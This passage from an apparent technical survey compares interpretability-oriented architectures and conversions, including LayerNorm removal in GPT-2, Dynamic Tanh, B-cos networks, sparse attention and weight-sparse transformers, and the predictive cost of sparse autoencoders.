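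Baroni and colleagues expected longer fine-tuning to close the gap, but it stayed roughly constant. They conclude that LayerNorm gives a small, lasting benefit. The size of the gap also depends on the recipe. Heimersheim's best version of GPT-2 Small reached 3.000 against 2.966 for its own control, a gap of 0.034, which is half the gap Baroni and colleagues found. That model had four times as many training steps, a different schedule and separate constants for unusual tokens, so we can't tell which change helped.

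On The Pile, a broader collection of text, Heimersheim's model trailed its control by 0.05. Heimersheim estimated that this gap is like using a model with 93 million parameters instead of 117 million, and wouldn't expect anyone to accept it in a commercial product. The gap matters much less for research on how language models work, since GPT-2 is already far from the best model available.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) reports that removing LayerNorm caused a smaller drop in performance, 0.009, in a GPT-2-sized model that already had sparse attention and a simpler activation function. However, the paper compares the model after 5,000 further training steps with the original, and has no control that kept LayerNorm and received the same training. The model without LayerNorm did better than the original on a second collection of text, which suggests that the extra training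 helped. Removing LayerNorm therefore probably reduces performance by more than 0.009.

### When a few tokens ruin the average

The Pile includes program code and legal documents as well as web pages. On 10,000 sequences from it, the original GPT-2 XL had a mean loss of 2.44, while the version that Baroni and colleagues made without LayerNorm had a mean loss of 130.2. The median loss per token rose only from 1.01 to 1.09.

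Three sequences caused almost all of the increase. Each has about 1,000 tokens, so their loss must average roughly 420,000 per token to raise the overall mean this much. The failures began at a form feed, a tab and a line break, each just after a line break. These characters, or the combinations they appeared in, were missing from the fine-tuning text. The loss then stayed in the hundreds or thousands in a court opinion, even for ordinary words, and passed a million in a file of C++ code.

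LayerNorm normally prevents losses this large. Before applying γ and β, the final LayerNorm scales every vector to almost the same length, which limits the size of the logits and therefore the loss. With a constant divisor, a vector a thousand times too long produces logits about a thousand times too large. The model then gives almost all the probability to one token, and if that token is wrong, the loss is enormous.

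Baroni and colleagues also tested on a version of The Pile that excludes every sequence containing a token missing from their sample of OpenWebText. GPT-2 XL scored 2.399 without LayerNorm, compared with 2.382 for the control and 2.374 for the original. These scores are a reasonable estimate for text like the fine-tuning data. They are a poor estimate for code and formatted documents, because the excluded tokens include the tab and the double line break, which are common in such text.

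GPT-2 Large has a milder form of the same problem. Without LayerNorm, its loss was 0.009 above the control's on the filtered text, but 0.127 above it on the full Pile. Testing it only on familiar text would have made it seem that removing LayerNorm barely affected the loss.

Kanavalau and colleagues avoided the extreme failure, although they also fine-tuned on OpenWebText. GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.65 on The Pile after they tapered every LayerNorm and 2.53 when they kept the final one, compared with 2.47 for the control. But in GPT-2 Large, the loss was higher when they kept the final LayerNorm (2.79) than when they tapered every one (2.65).

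They also explain why the final layer is harder to remove than the others. LayerNorm stops the length of the last vector from affecting the logits. Once it is removed, the model can lower its training loss by making the vector longer whenever its top answer is right. For example, doubling two logits from (2, 0) to (4, 0) raises the probability of the first answer from 0.88 to 0.98. Training therefore keeps increasing the logits, and the model becomes overconfident. The auxiliary loss of Baroni and colleagues doesn't fully prevent this, because all the vectors can grow together and still have equal standard deviations. Kanavalau and colleagues instead penalise departures from a fixed size, which they measure before the tapering starts. They leave open how well their models handle unusual activations or unfamiliar kinds of text.

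### What became easier to analyse

Direct logit attribution estimates how much one component contributes to a logit. It takes the vector the component adds to the residual stream, divides it by the σ recorded for that token, and applies the output weights. The exact direct effect is the change in the logit when we subtract the component's vector just before the final LayerNorm and recompute σ.

Suppose a logit in the earlier example is computed from the normalised vector as (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)/4. Direct logit attribution gives B a contribution of zero, because B's entries cancel. But the logit is 0.6 with B and 1.0 without it, so B's true direct effect is −0.4. If the divisor is always 5, the logit is 0.6 with or without B, and the attribution of zero is correct.

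Baroni and colleagues compared the two measures for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, over 1,000 sequences. The average error was 49% of the average direct effect in the original model, 58% in the fine-tuned control and 0% in the model without LayerNorm. The error in the last model must be zero because its output layer is linear. The 49% figure is more informative because it shows how misleading the usual approximation can be in an ordinary model. Even an exact direct effect leaves out a component's effect through later blocks.

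Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate, although many researchers had blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors. Attribution patching approximates a slower method, activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another and see how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates this change from the gradient, so it is exact only if the output depends linearly on the activations. On 480 prompts where the model had to work out which of two people a sentence refers to, the errors were about the same size with and without LayerNorm. A post by the same team, also called *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, concludes that other non-linear steps, such as those in attention and the MLP blocks, must be the main cause.

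The experiments also showed that LayerNorm helps regulate the original model's confidence. Some neurons in the last MLP block, known as confidence neurons, add large vectors in directions that the output weights map almost to zero. Like B in the example, these vectors increase σ, so the final LayerNorm shrinks everything else. This makes the model less confident without changing its ranking of the possible tokens. In the original GPT-2 Medium, removing the context-dependent part of the three main confidence neurons lowered the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, by more than 3%, but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, the same neurons had no measurable effect.

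Baroni and colleagues found that the models without LayerNorm were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the typical gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy widened from about 0.02 to 0.034. Some of this overconfidence could come from fine-tuning, because in GPT-2 XL the fine-tuned control was the most confident model, with an entropy of 2.358, compared with 2.381 without LayerNorm and 2.396 in the original.

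Losing confidence neurons doesn't explain the worse predictions either. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three such neurons in the control version of GPT-2 Small, its entropy matched that of the model without LayerNorm, but its loss was still about 0.06 lower.

A model without LayerNorm is therefore easier to analyse partly because it no longer does everything the original did. Heimersheim hopes findings about such a model will carry over to the original, but says this is unknown. Findings about confidence neurons clearly don't carry over.

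A linear final layer also makes some proofs easier. In Somani's model, the gap between the logits of two answers is a linear function of the last vector. If the gap is 2 and the absolute differences between the two answers' output weights add up to 100, the preferred answer can't change unless some activation in that vector changes by at least 0.02. Somani used this to prove that, for 1,280 specific prompts, a small part of the model would still choose the right closing quotation mark after any change of up to 0.01 in each of these activations. Removing LayerNorm wasn't enough to make the proof practical, because attention still multiplies activations together. Somani also had to replace the attention head involved with a short program.

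### Newer models and Dynamic Tanh

These conversions all use GPT-2 or models of similar size and design. Kanavalau and colleagues also tried a more modern architecture, with RMSNorm and other features of the Llama models, but they trained it from scratch on simple children's stories and only at sizes up to 30 million parameters. Removing the normalisation from every layer raised its loss by 0.8% to 1.8%. None of these papers converts a trained model with tens of billions of parameters. Baroni and colleagues had to do a lot of compute-intensive tuning even for GPT-2 Large and XL. The conference version of their paper has the more cautious title *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

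Larger models can do without normalisation if they keep a non-linear function in its place. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, introduced Dynamic Tanh, which computes

γ tanh(αx) + β

separately for each activation, with a learned α. The tanh function is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Zhu and colleagues chose it because plots of LayerNorm's outputs against its inputs often have this shape. About 99% of the points lie on the nearly straight part, and LayerNorm squashes the extreme values that remain.

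They trained Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from scratch on 200 billion tokens. The final training loss with Dynamic Tanh was at most 0.01 higher than with RMSNorm, and for the two largest models the losses were the same. When they replaced tanh with a straight line in image transformers, training failed. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, but found that a straight line cut off at fixed upper and lower limits trains almost as well as LayerNorm. Their preferred function, another S-shaped curve, reached 82.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.3% for LayerNorm.

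Limiting extreme values therefore seems necessary when such networks train from scratch, while a trained GPT-2 can learn to work without it. Fine-tuning may succeed because it teaches the model to stop producing extreme values on familiar text, as it did for the first token. If so, the failures on The Pile happen when unfamiliar text makes the model produce extreme values again.

Dynamic Tanh doesn't always perform as well as normalisation. Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, trained GPT-2-style models with 64 million to 3.8 billion parameters on up to 118 million tokens. With the most data, Dynamic Tanh raised the loss by 10% to 28%. With only one million tokens, it lowered the smallest model's loss by 27%, apparently because limiting the activations reduced overfitting. Two of six Llama-style runs failed to learn. Verma used far less text than is usual for models of these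 sizes, so the results don't contradict those of Zhu and colleagues.

Dynamic Tanh solves only part of the interpretability problem. Each output depends on a single activation, so a component no longer rescales every channel at once. *SCALAR* (2025) uses it for this reason, since computing the derivatives of an MLP block's outputs with respect to its inputs then takes much less computation. But the separate effects of contributions to the same channel still don't sum to their combined effect. If α is 1 and two components each add 1 to an activation, tanh gives 0.96 for both together and 0.76 for either alone, so we can't say how much of the 0.96 comes from each.

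## Can every layer of a trained network be converted by fine-tuning?

Researchers have converted every layer of several image classifiers, and the attention in every layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model, with small average losses in performance. These methods go further than making LayerNorm linear because they change how units combine their inputs or how many connections they use. They also tend to need far more training than the single epoch Chen and colleagues used for concept whitening. For one of the most readable designs, in which almost every weight is zero, training a new network still gives the best results.

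### Rewarding weights that match their inputs

An ordinary unit computes the dot product of its inputs x and its weights w, which equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, give the weights a length of 1 and raise the cosine to a power B:

B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ |cos θ|^B × sign(cos θ).

With B = 1, this is an ordinary linear unit. With a larger B, the output shrinks whenever the inputs and weights point in different directions. For example, the input (3, 4) has length 5. A unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) points the same way and outputs 5 for any B. A unit with weights (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 with the input, so it outputs 3 when B is 1 and 1.8 when B is 2.

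A unit's output cannot exceed the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only when the unit's weights line up with the input. Training rewards a large output for the correct class, so it pushes the weights in every layer towards patterns found in that class. In a small two-class problem, Böhle and colleagues found that the best weights for a class depended on where the other class lay at B = 1, but at high B they pointed at the class itself regardless of the other's location.

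We can also write the output as (|cos θ|^(B−1) w) · x, which is a linear unit whose weights depend on the input. For the input (3, 4) and B = 2, the unit with weights (1, 0) acts like a linear unit with weights (0.6, 0). A whole layer is then a matrix multiplied by the layer's input, and we can multiply the matrices of successive layers together:

f(x) = W_L(a_L) … W₂(a₂) W₁(x) x = W(x) x,

where a₂ to a_L are the inputs to the later layers. For each image, the network reduces to a single matrix W(x). If we multiply each pixel by its weight in the row for "bed", we get that pixel's contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the network's output for "bed".

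For example, suppose two units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) feed a third with weights (0.6, 0.8), and B = 2 for all three. Given the input (3, 4), the first two units output 1.8 and 3.2, and the third outputs 3.61. The combined weights are (0.36, 0.63), so the input values 3 and 4 contribute 1.07 and 2.54 to the final output.

Ordinary ReLU networks can be written in a similar form, W(x)x + b(x), but the bias term b(x) can't be attributed to particular pixels, and the weights usually look like noise. B-cos networks have no biases, and the pressure on their weights to align with the inputs makes the rows of W(x) resemble the objects in the image.

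The contributions add up exactly to the output, but they don't show how the output would change if the input changed. For the input (3, 4), the unit with weights (1, 0) outputs 1.8, and the linear map attributes all of it to the first number. Yet setting the second number to zero raises the output to 3, because the second number affects the cosine, which the map treats as fixed. Direct logit attribution has the same weakness when it treats LayerNorm's divisor as fixed.

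### Converting a trained image classifier

Böhle and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, whereas *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) starts from the weights of an ordinary trained network.

The first changes leave the trained network's predictions unchanged. B-cos networks receive six colour channels, (r, g, b, 1−r, 1−g, 1−b), which lets us display W(x) in colour. After normalisation, each extra channel is the negative of an original one. The conversion therefore replaces each original channel's weight w with w/2 and gives the matching extra channel the weight −w/2. For a normalised value s, the two channels together contribute (w/2)s + (−w/2)(−s) = ws, as the original channel did alone.

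The conversion keeps the ReLUs, because a ReLU multiplies its input by either 1 or 0 and so can be part of the linear map. Attention can be too, if we treat the attention weights for each image as fixed. Each unit's weight vector also keeps its trained length, since a batch normalisation layer directly after the unit would cancel any rescaling.

Arya and colleagues then set all the biases to zero and raise B from 1 to 2. Both steps change the predictions, so they fine-tune the network on ImageNet. They also tried raising B gradually, learning B during training, and shrinking the biases slowly, but making the changes abruptly worked about as well. In contrast, GPT-2 had broken down when Heimersheim replaced all its LayerNorms at once. One reason for the difference may be that these classifiers had 90 epochs to recover.

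To measure how well W(x) locates the evidence for a class, Arya and colleagues arranged images of different classes in a 3 × 3 grid and calculated what share of the positive contributions to each class fell on that class's image. Contributions spread evenly would score 11%. The original ResNet18 scored 21.4%, the converted one 87.6%, and a B-cos network trained from scratch 87.4%. A converted network that kept its biases had almost the same accuracy but scored only 47.2%, so removing the biases made the explanations much better.

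The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. ViT stands for vision transformer, and a convolutional stem is a few convolutional layers placed before the transformer. The last column shows the number of epochs the converted network needed to match a B-cos network trained from scratch.

| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Change from original | Epochs to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
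| ResNet18 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 71.5 | +1.7 | 29 |
| ResNet50, older weights | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 | +0.4 | 46 |
| ResNet50, newer weights | 80.9 | 75.9 | 77.3 | −3.6 | 10 |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 | +1.9 | 18 |
| ViT, tiny | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 | −1.0 | 10 |
| ViT, small | 74.4 | 69.2 | 75.2 | +0.8 | 10 |
| ViT, base | 75.3 | 74.4 | 75.3 | 0.0 | 57 |
| ViT, large | 75.8 | 75.1 | 75.5 | −0.3 | 66 |
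| ViT with convolutional stem, tiny | 72.6 | 67.3 | 72.3 | −0.3 | 10 |
| ViT with convolutional stem, small | 75.7 | 74.5 | 76.0 | +0.3 | 32 |
| ViT with convolutional stem, base | 76.8 | 77.1 | 76.7 | −0.1 | never |
| ViT with convolutional stem, large | 77.9 | 77.8 | 77.1 | −0.8 | never |

Accuracy rose in five networks, fell in six and stayed the same in one, with an average change of about −0.1 points. If one version of a network is right and the other wrong on 10% of the 50,000 validation images, the 95% interval for each change is about ±0.3 points, so several of the small changes could be due to chance.

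The gains are hard to interpret because the table has no fine-tuned control. An ordinary ResNet18 might also have improved with 90 more epochs.

The strongest network, a ResNet50 with newer weights, lost the most from conversion, at 3.6 points. The newer weights came from longer training with heavier data augmentation (random alterations to the training images). They started 4.8 points ahead of the older ResNet50 weights but were only 0.8 points ahead after conversion. The fine-tuning may have undone the benefits of the better training recipe, in which case an ordinary network with the same fine-tuning would also have got worse.

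Conversion has a clearer advantage over training a B-cos network from scratch. Converted networks were 2.5 points more accurate on average, and they reached the accuracy of networks trained from scratch 5.2 times faster. That speed-up is an average over ten networks and excludes the two that never reached that accuracy.

### Converting CLIP and BERT

Arya and colleagues also converted the image half of CLIP. They trained the converted network to reproduce the original's output for each image, using either ImageNet or CC3M, a collection of captioned photographs. Then they tested it zero-shot, matching each image to the nearest class description without training on the test categories.

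Arya and colleagues call the results competitive. The converted networks consistently beat Text2Concept, which trains one linear layer to translate the output of a frozen B-cos network into CLIP's latent space. Beating Text2Concept is weak evidence that conversion preserves accuracy, though. Arya and colleagues say the converted networks came closer to the original CLIP's accuracy than Text2Concept did, but they don't say the networks matched it.

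The maps that explained CLIP's overall score for how well an image matches a phrase were rather diffuse. They became much sharper when Arya and colleagues gave more weight to the parts of the image that best matched the phrase. But CLIP does not use this reweighted score to classify the image.

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, adapted the method to BERT and two similar language models for text classification. They removed the biases, including those in LayerNorm, set B to 1.5, and combined the conversion with fine-tuning for the task. Accuracy was about one point lower than with ordinary fine-tuning on news topics and on hate speech, and 4.2 points lower on film reviews (89.9%, down from 94.1%).

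More training recovered part of that loss. When Wang and colleagues first trained the converted BERT on unlabelled text for 20 epochs, and then on the reviews for five, it reached 91.8%. The remaining gap of 2.3 points suggests that the new architecture itself reduces performance, although more training might narrow the gap.

The explanations did improve. Wang and colleagues masked the words an explanation ranked most important and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. For news topics, it fell by an average of 64 points with the B-cos explanations and 52 with the best after-the-fact method on an ordinary BERT. Five annotators also found the B-cos explanations easier to understand and agreed with them more.

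On the hate-speech data, accuracy peaked at B = 1.25 and declined at higher values, where the model also relied more on misleading cues. Of the test posts containing the word "black", 49% had a hate-speech label. Ordinary BERT predicted that label for 53% of them, the B-cos model with B = 1.5 for 57%, and the one with B = 2.5 for 74%. The conversion made this bias worse, although clearer explanations may help a person notice it.

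### Closing attention edges in a trained language model

An attention head compares a token's query with the keys of that token and every earlier one, then uses a softmax to turn the results into weights. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so every possible edge between two tokens carries some information. An ordinary penalty could make the weights small but not zero.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to each edge. The gate between tokens i and j is open with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), where q is the query, k is the key, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. If qᵢ · kⱼ is 3, the gate opens 95% of the time, and if it is −3, 5% of the time. The head's output becomes

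(A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ/√d)) V,

where A contains a 1 for each open gate and a 0 for each closed one, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, V holds the information to copy, and d is the length of a key. If the softmax weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and only the first gate is open, the head copies 0.7 times the first token's information and nothing from the others.

The gates use the model's existing queries and keys, so its trained weights remain compatible. Some gates closed immediately, which disrupted predictions at first, but the models recovered within a few training steps. Random on/off choices have no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation of them to calculate weight updates.

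The method then closes as many gates as it can without letting the predictions get too bad. It minimises the expected number of open edges, subject to the cross-entropy loss staying at or below a target τ:

max over λ > 0, min over the model's weights, of [expected open edges + λ(loss − τ)].

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how much the loss matters relative to the edges. If the target loss is 3.50, a loss of 3.52 makes λ rise, so training focuses more on improving predictions. A loss of 3.48 makes λ fall, so training closes more edges.

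Draye and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small. For OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They also trained the sparse models to imitate the originals' predictions, which made training more stable.

| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Edges still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
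| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their target losses. Draye and colleagues chose these targets, so the final losses don't show how much performance must be lost to make attention sparse. The experiment measured how few edges the models needed at that loss. The target is like the margin in a non-inferiority test, except that training is designed to use the whole margin, because it can close more gates whenever the loss is below the target.

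An increase of 0.04 means the typical probability given to the right token falls by about 4%. This drop is small, but it makes the paper's phrase "without sacrificing performance" too strong. The sparse model largely kept the original's scores on a subset of OLMo's usual benchmarks.

The 0.02 increase in GPT-2's loss may understate the effect of sparse attention, because the experiment compares the fine-tuned sparse model with the original model, which had no extra fine-tuning. When Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary GPT-2 Small on the same collection of web text, its loss fell by 0.09. If ordinary fine-tuning would have helped Draye and colleagues' model as much, sparse attention raised its loss by about 0.11. This is a rough estimate, because the two experiments used different recipes. Ordinary fine-tuning would probably have helped OLMo less, since Draye and colleagues fine-tuned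 it on the same data that its developers had used to train it.

They also trained GPT-2 on sequences of only 64 tokens, although it can read 1,024. If each token can attend to itself and every earlier token, a 64-token sequence has 2,080 possible edges per head, so 0.22% is about five edges. For OLMo, which was trained on 512-token sequences, the number of open edges works out to roughly one per token in each head. The experiments don't show whether such sparse attention would be enough for long documents.

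### Smaller circuits

Draye and colleagues used activation patching to find circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. They ranked the attention heads by how much each affected the answer, kept the highest-ranked heads active, and froze the others. Then they counted how many heads it took to account for 90% of the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and a wrong one.

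To continue a repeated string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 attention heads and the sparse one needed 9. The heads in the sparse model also had a cleaner pattern, in which each token attended to one earlier token at a fixed distance. Across the other tasks and both models, the original circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads and 5.4 to 97 times as many edges as the sparse ones.

The reduction in edges is partly automatic, because the method has already closed more than 99% of them. The reduction in heads is much smaller, but it is better evidence that the computation has become simpler, because the training objective has no term for the number of heads.

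Another test traced how the model completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". In the sparse GPT-2, five heads carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer, compared with more than forty in the original. However, these circuits are in the fine-tuned model, and nobody has shown that the nine heads that copy letters in sparse GPT-2 are the core of the 61 in the original.

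### Training a model with almost no weights

Sparse attention reduces the connections between tokens, but the weight matrices stay dense, so each neuron still takes input from almost every channel. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made the weights themselves sparse. They started with a dense network and, after each training step, kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

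In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) see SoLU's problem with LayerNorm as a reason to constrain the whole network in this way. LayerNorm could enlarge the signals that SoLU had shrunk, but a weight of exactly zero passes no signal for LayerNorm to enlarge.

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and designed 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss with activations outside the circuit fixed at their averages. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. Performance on a task fell sharply when they removed its circuit alone.

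People can read some of these circuits completely. For example, the circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

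Understanding a circuit also let Gao and colleagues predict mistakes. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, a model averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute this average, and the model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which is some evidence that they use a similar method.

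Sparser weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. The 16-fold comparison is therefore between models that have equal losses but need very different amounts of computation. With equal computation, the dense model would predict much better.

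### Bridges to an existing model

To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it and connected the two with bridges. Before every attention and MLP block, an encoder maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder maps them back.

Several losses keep the two models aligned. One penalises errors in the translations. Others penalise differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge, and finish in the other. With L blocks there are 2^L ways to mix the two models, so Gao and colleagues trained only on hybrid runs that switch models once.

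In one test, the researchers gave the dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they set the channel for quotation mark type to its value for a single mark, then used the bridge to translate this change for the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, a similar change made the dense model treat a line starting with "return" more like one starting with "while", though the effect was weaker.

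The dense model loses no accuracy because it stays unchanged. But Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies, since the second model may reach the same answers in a different way. Bridges reduce that risk by comparing the two models at every block, not only at the output. Two successful tests on a four-layer model are promising but far from showing that the sparse model explains the dense one in general.

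### Making trained weights sparse

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, convert the dense weights directly. They approximate each weight matrix W by a product AB, in which both A and B consist mostly of zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a new unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. The method chooses A and B to minimise the average of

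‖hW − hAB‖²

over typical inputs h, with a limit on the number of nonzero entries. It therefore makes its errors mainly in directions that the model seldom uses.

Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, which cut the number of nonzero weights by about 68%. The loss was 3.90 before they fine-tuned the remaining weights and 3.44 afterwards. They also used Gao and colleagues' approach to train a model of the same size and sparsity from scratch, and it reached a loss of 3.45. The conversion used 21 million tokens, not counting the text on which OpenAI originally trained GPT-2, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion.

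This shows that a weight-sparse model doesn't have to start from random weights. But the comparison is with another sparse model, not the original GPT-2, so it doesn't show whether the conversion preserves performance. A third of the converted model's weights are also still nonzero, compared with one in 1,000 in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

We can factor any matrix exactly if we allow dense factors, which leaves the predictions unchanged. Yan and colleagues tried two such factorisations on one GPT-2 matrix, and both needed more connections than the sparse version to perform the same tasks. The units in both read from and write to almost every channel, so the factorisations are no easier to trace than the original matrix.

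### What each method lets us read

Suppose a model has to close a Python string with the right quotation mark. A B-cos version would show how much each earlier token contributed to the answer. With sparse attention, we could see which heads read from the opening mark, but not what they copied from it. In a weight-sparse model, we could follow the signal from one neuron to the next. A model can therefore be interpretable in one of these ways but not another.

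None of the methods provides names for a network's units. In a B-cos classifier, only the outputs have names, because they are the classes. Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit, and many nodes in the more complicated circuits still had several roles.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated part of this work. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. The rule passed if it covered at most half of the text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only everywhere else recovered no more than 25%.

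On new text, rules passed reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights sampled in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, and for 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. Those two models were trained on different data. In a fairer comparison, between two models with the same architecture that were both trained on simple stories, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparsity therefore seems to make individual weights easier to describe, but most of a sparse model's nonzero weights still have no short description that works. A successful rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

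## What do sparse-feature and concept layers cost in large language models?

Researchers can leave a language model's weights unchanged and rewrite the activations at one layer as a sum of a few features. In 2026 tests on nine models, doing this at one middle layer raised the cross-entropy loss by 0.08 to 0.24 nats (the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms, including all those given so far). The increase grows quickly when researchers change several layers at once. Researchers have also built layers of named concepts into models with 8 billion parameters, but we have no equally direct measure of how much these layers affect predictive performance.

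### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations

Let x be the residual stream vector for one token. A common kind of sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The encoder W_enc gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder W_dec is the direction of one feature. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features, weighted by their scores, and b is a learned offset. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² over many tokens. It uses no concept labels, so people or another language model must name the features afterwards by looking at the text that activates them.

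An older version uses a ReLU instead of TopK and adds λ times the sum of the scores to the training loss. This penalty pushes most scores to zero but also shrinks the ones that should stay large, which is one reason Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues preferred TopK in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

Suppose there are two channels and three features with directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Each feature's score is the dot product of its direction with the activation, and we keep only the highest-scoring feature (k = 1). The activation (3, 4) gets scores of 3, 5 and 4, and the second feature reconstructs it exactly, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The activation (4, 3) gets scores of 4, 4.8 and 3, and its reconstruction is 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84), which loses about 8% of its squared length.

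We splice the SAE into the model by passing its reconstruction x̂ to the next layer in place of x. The splice cost is the resulting rise in cross-entropy loss. Like a strict concept bottleneck, a spliced SAE has no residual path, so the later layers don't receive any information in x that x̂ leaves out.

An SAE's features can be meaningless even if splicing it into a model reduces performance only slightly. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with k = 1. It would have a separate feature for each possible activation, like a lookup table, and so would capture none of the activations' structure.

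### The cost of replacing one layer

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the middle layers of several language models. Each SAE had four times as many features as the layer had channels, and 64 could be active at once. In GPT-2, for example, the SAE had to represent 768 numbers with 64 of its 3,072 features. The last column of the table shows how much a modified SAE, explained below, reduces predictive performance.

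| Model | Original loss | Splice cost | Splice cost with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 0.147 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

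The language models had no extra training, so the right baseline is the original model. An increase in loss of 0.081 means that the typical probability given to the right token falls by 8%, and an increase of 0.238 means that it falls by 21%. Loss increases show no clear trend with model size, since the largest and one of the smallest occurred in models with about 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each figure comes from one SAE and about 18,000 predictions, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

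Larger SAEs would probably do better. Delisle and Tan trained theirs on only 5 million tokens. In GPT-2, doubling the number of features reduced one measure of reconstruction error by 12%, and doubling the number of active features reduced it by 24%. But doubling the active features also makes each activation harder to read, because its explanation has twice as many parts.

Researchers often report the share of variance that an SAE explains, which can make the reconstruction look far better than it is. The SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance and still had a splice cost of 0.115. The reason is that a few tokens have enormous activations, like the first token in GPT-2, and these lie mostly along one direction. If that direction holds a share w of the variance, then

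unexplained share = w × (unexplained share along it) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share elsewhere).

In Qwen, the main direction accounts for 99.89% of the total (w). The SAE reconstructed that direction almost perfectly and left 33% of the remaining 0.11% unexplained, which is only 0.04% of the total.

Delisle and Tan's modification, called bypass, removes the component along the main direction before the SAE and adds it back afterwards through a residual path that carries a single number. Bypass reduced the performance loss from splicing in the SAE by 44% in Qwen and by 1% to 11% in the other models. On tokens with enormous activations, the ordinary SAEs that Delisle and Tan examined used about 63 of their 64 active features to rebuild that direction.

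Bypass also made the features more consistent across training runs. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one from the reconstruction raises the loss. In GPT-2 without bypass, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start. Across the affected models, 4% to 40% of the top 50 had a match in another run without bypass, compared with 73% to 99.5% with it. Without bypass, a list of a model's most important features may mostly reflect the SAE's random start.

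### Why a small rise in loss can matter

In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million features on GPT-4 and inserted it about five sixths of the way through the model. With the SAE in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

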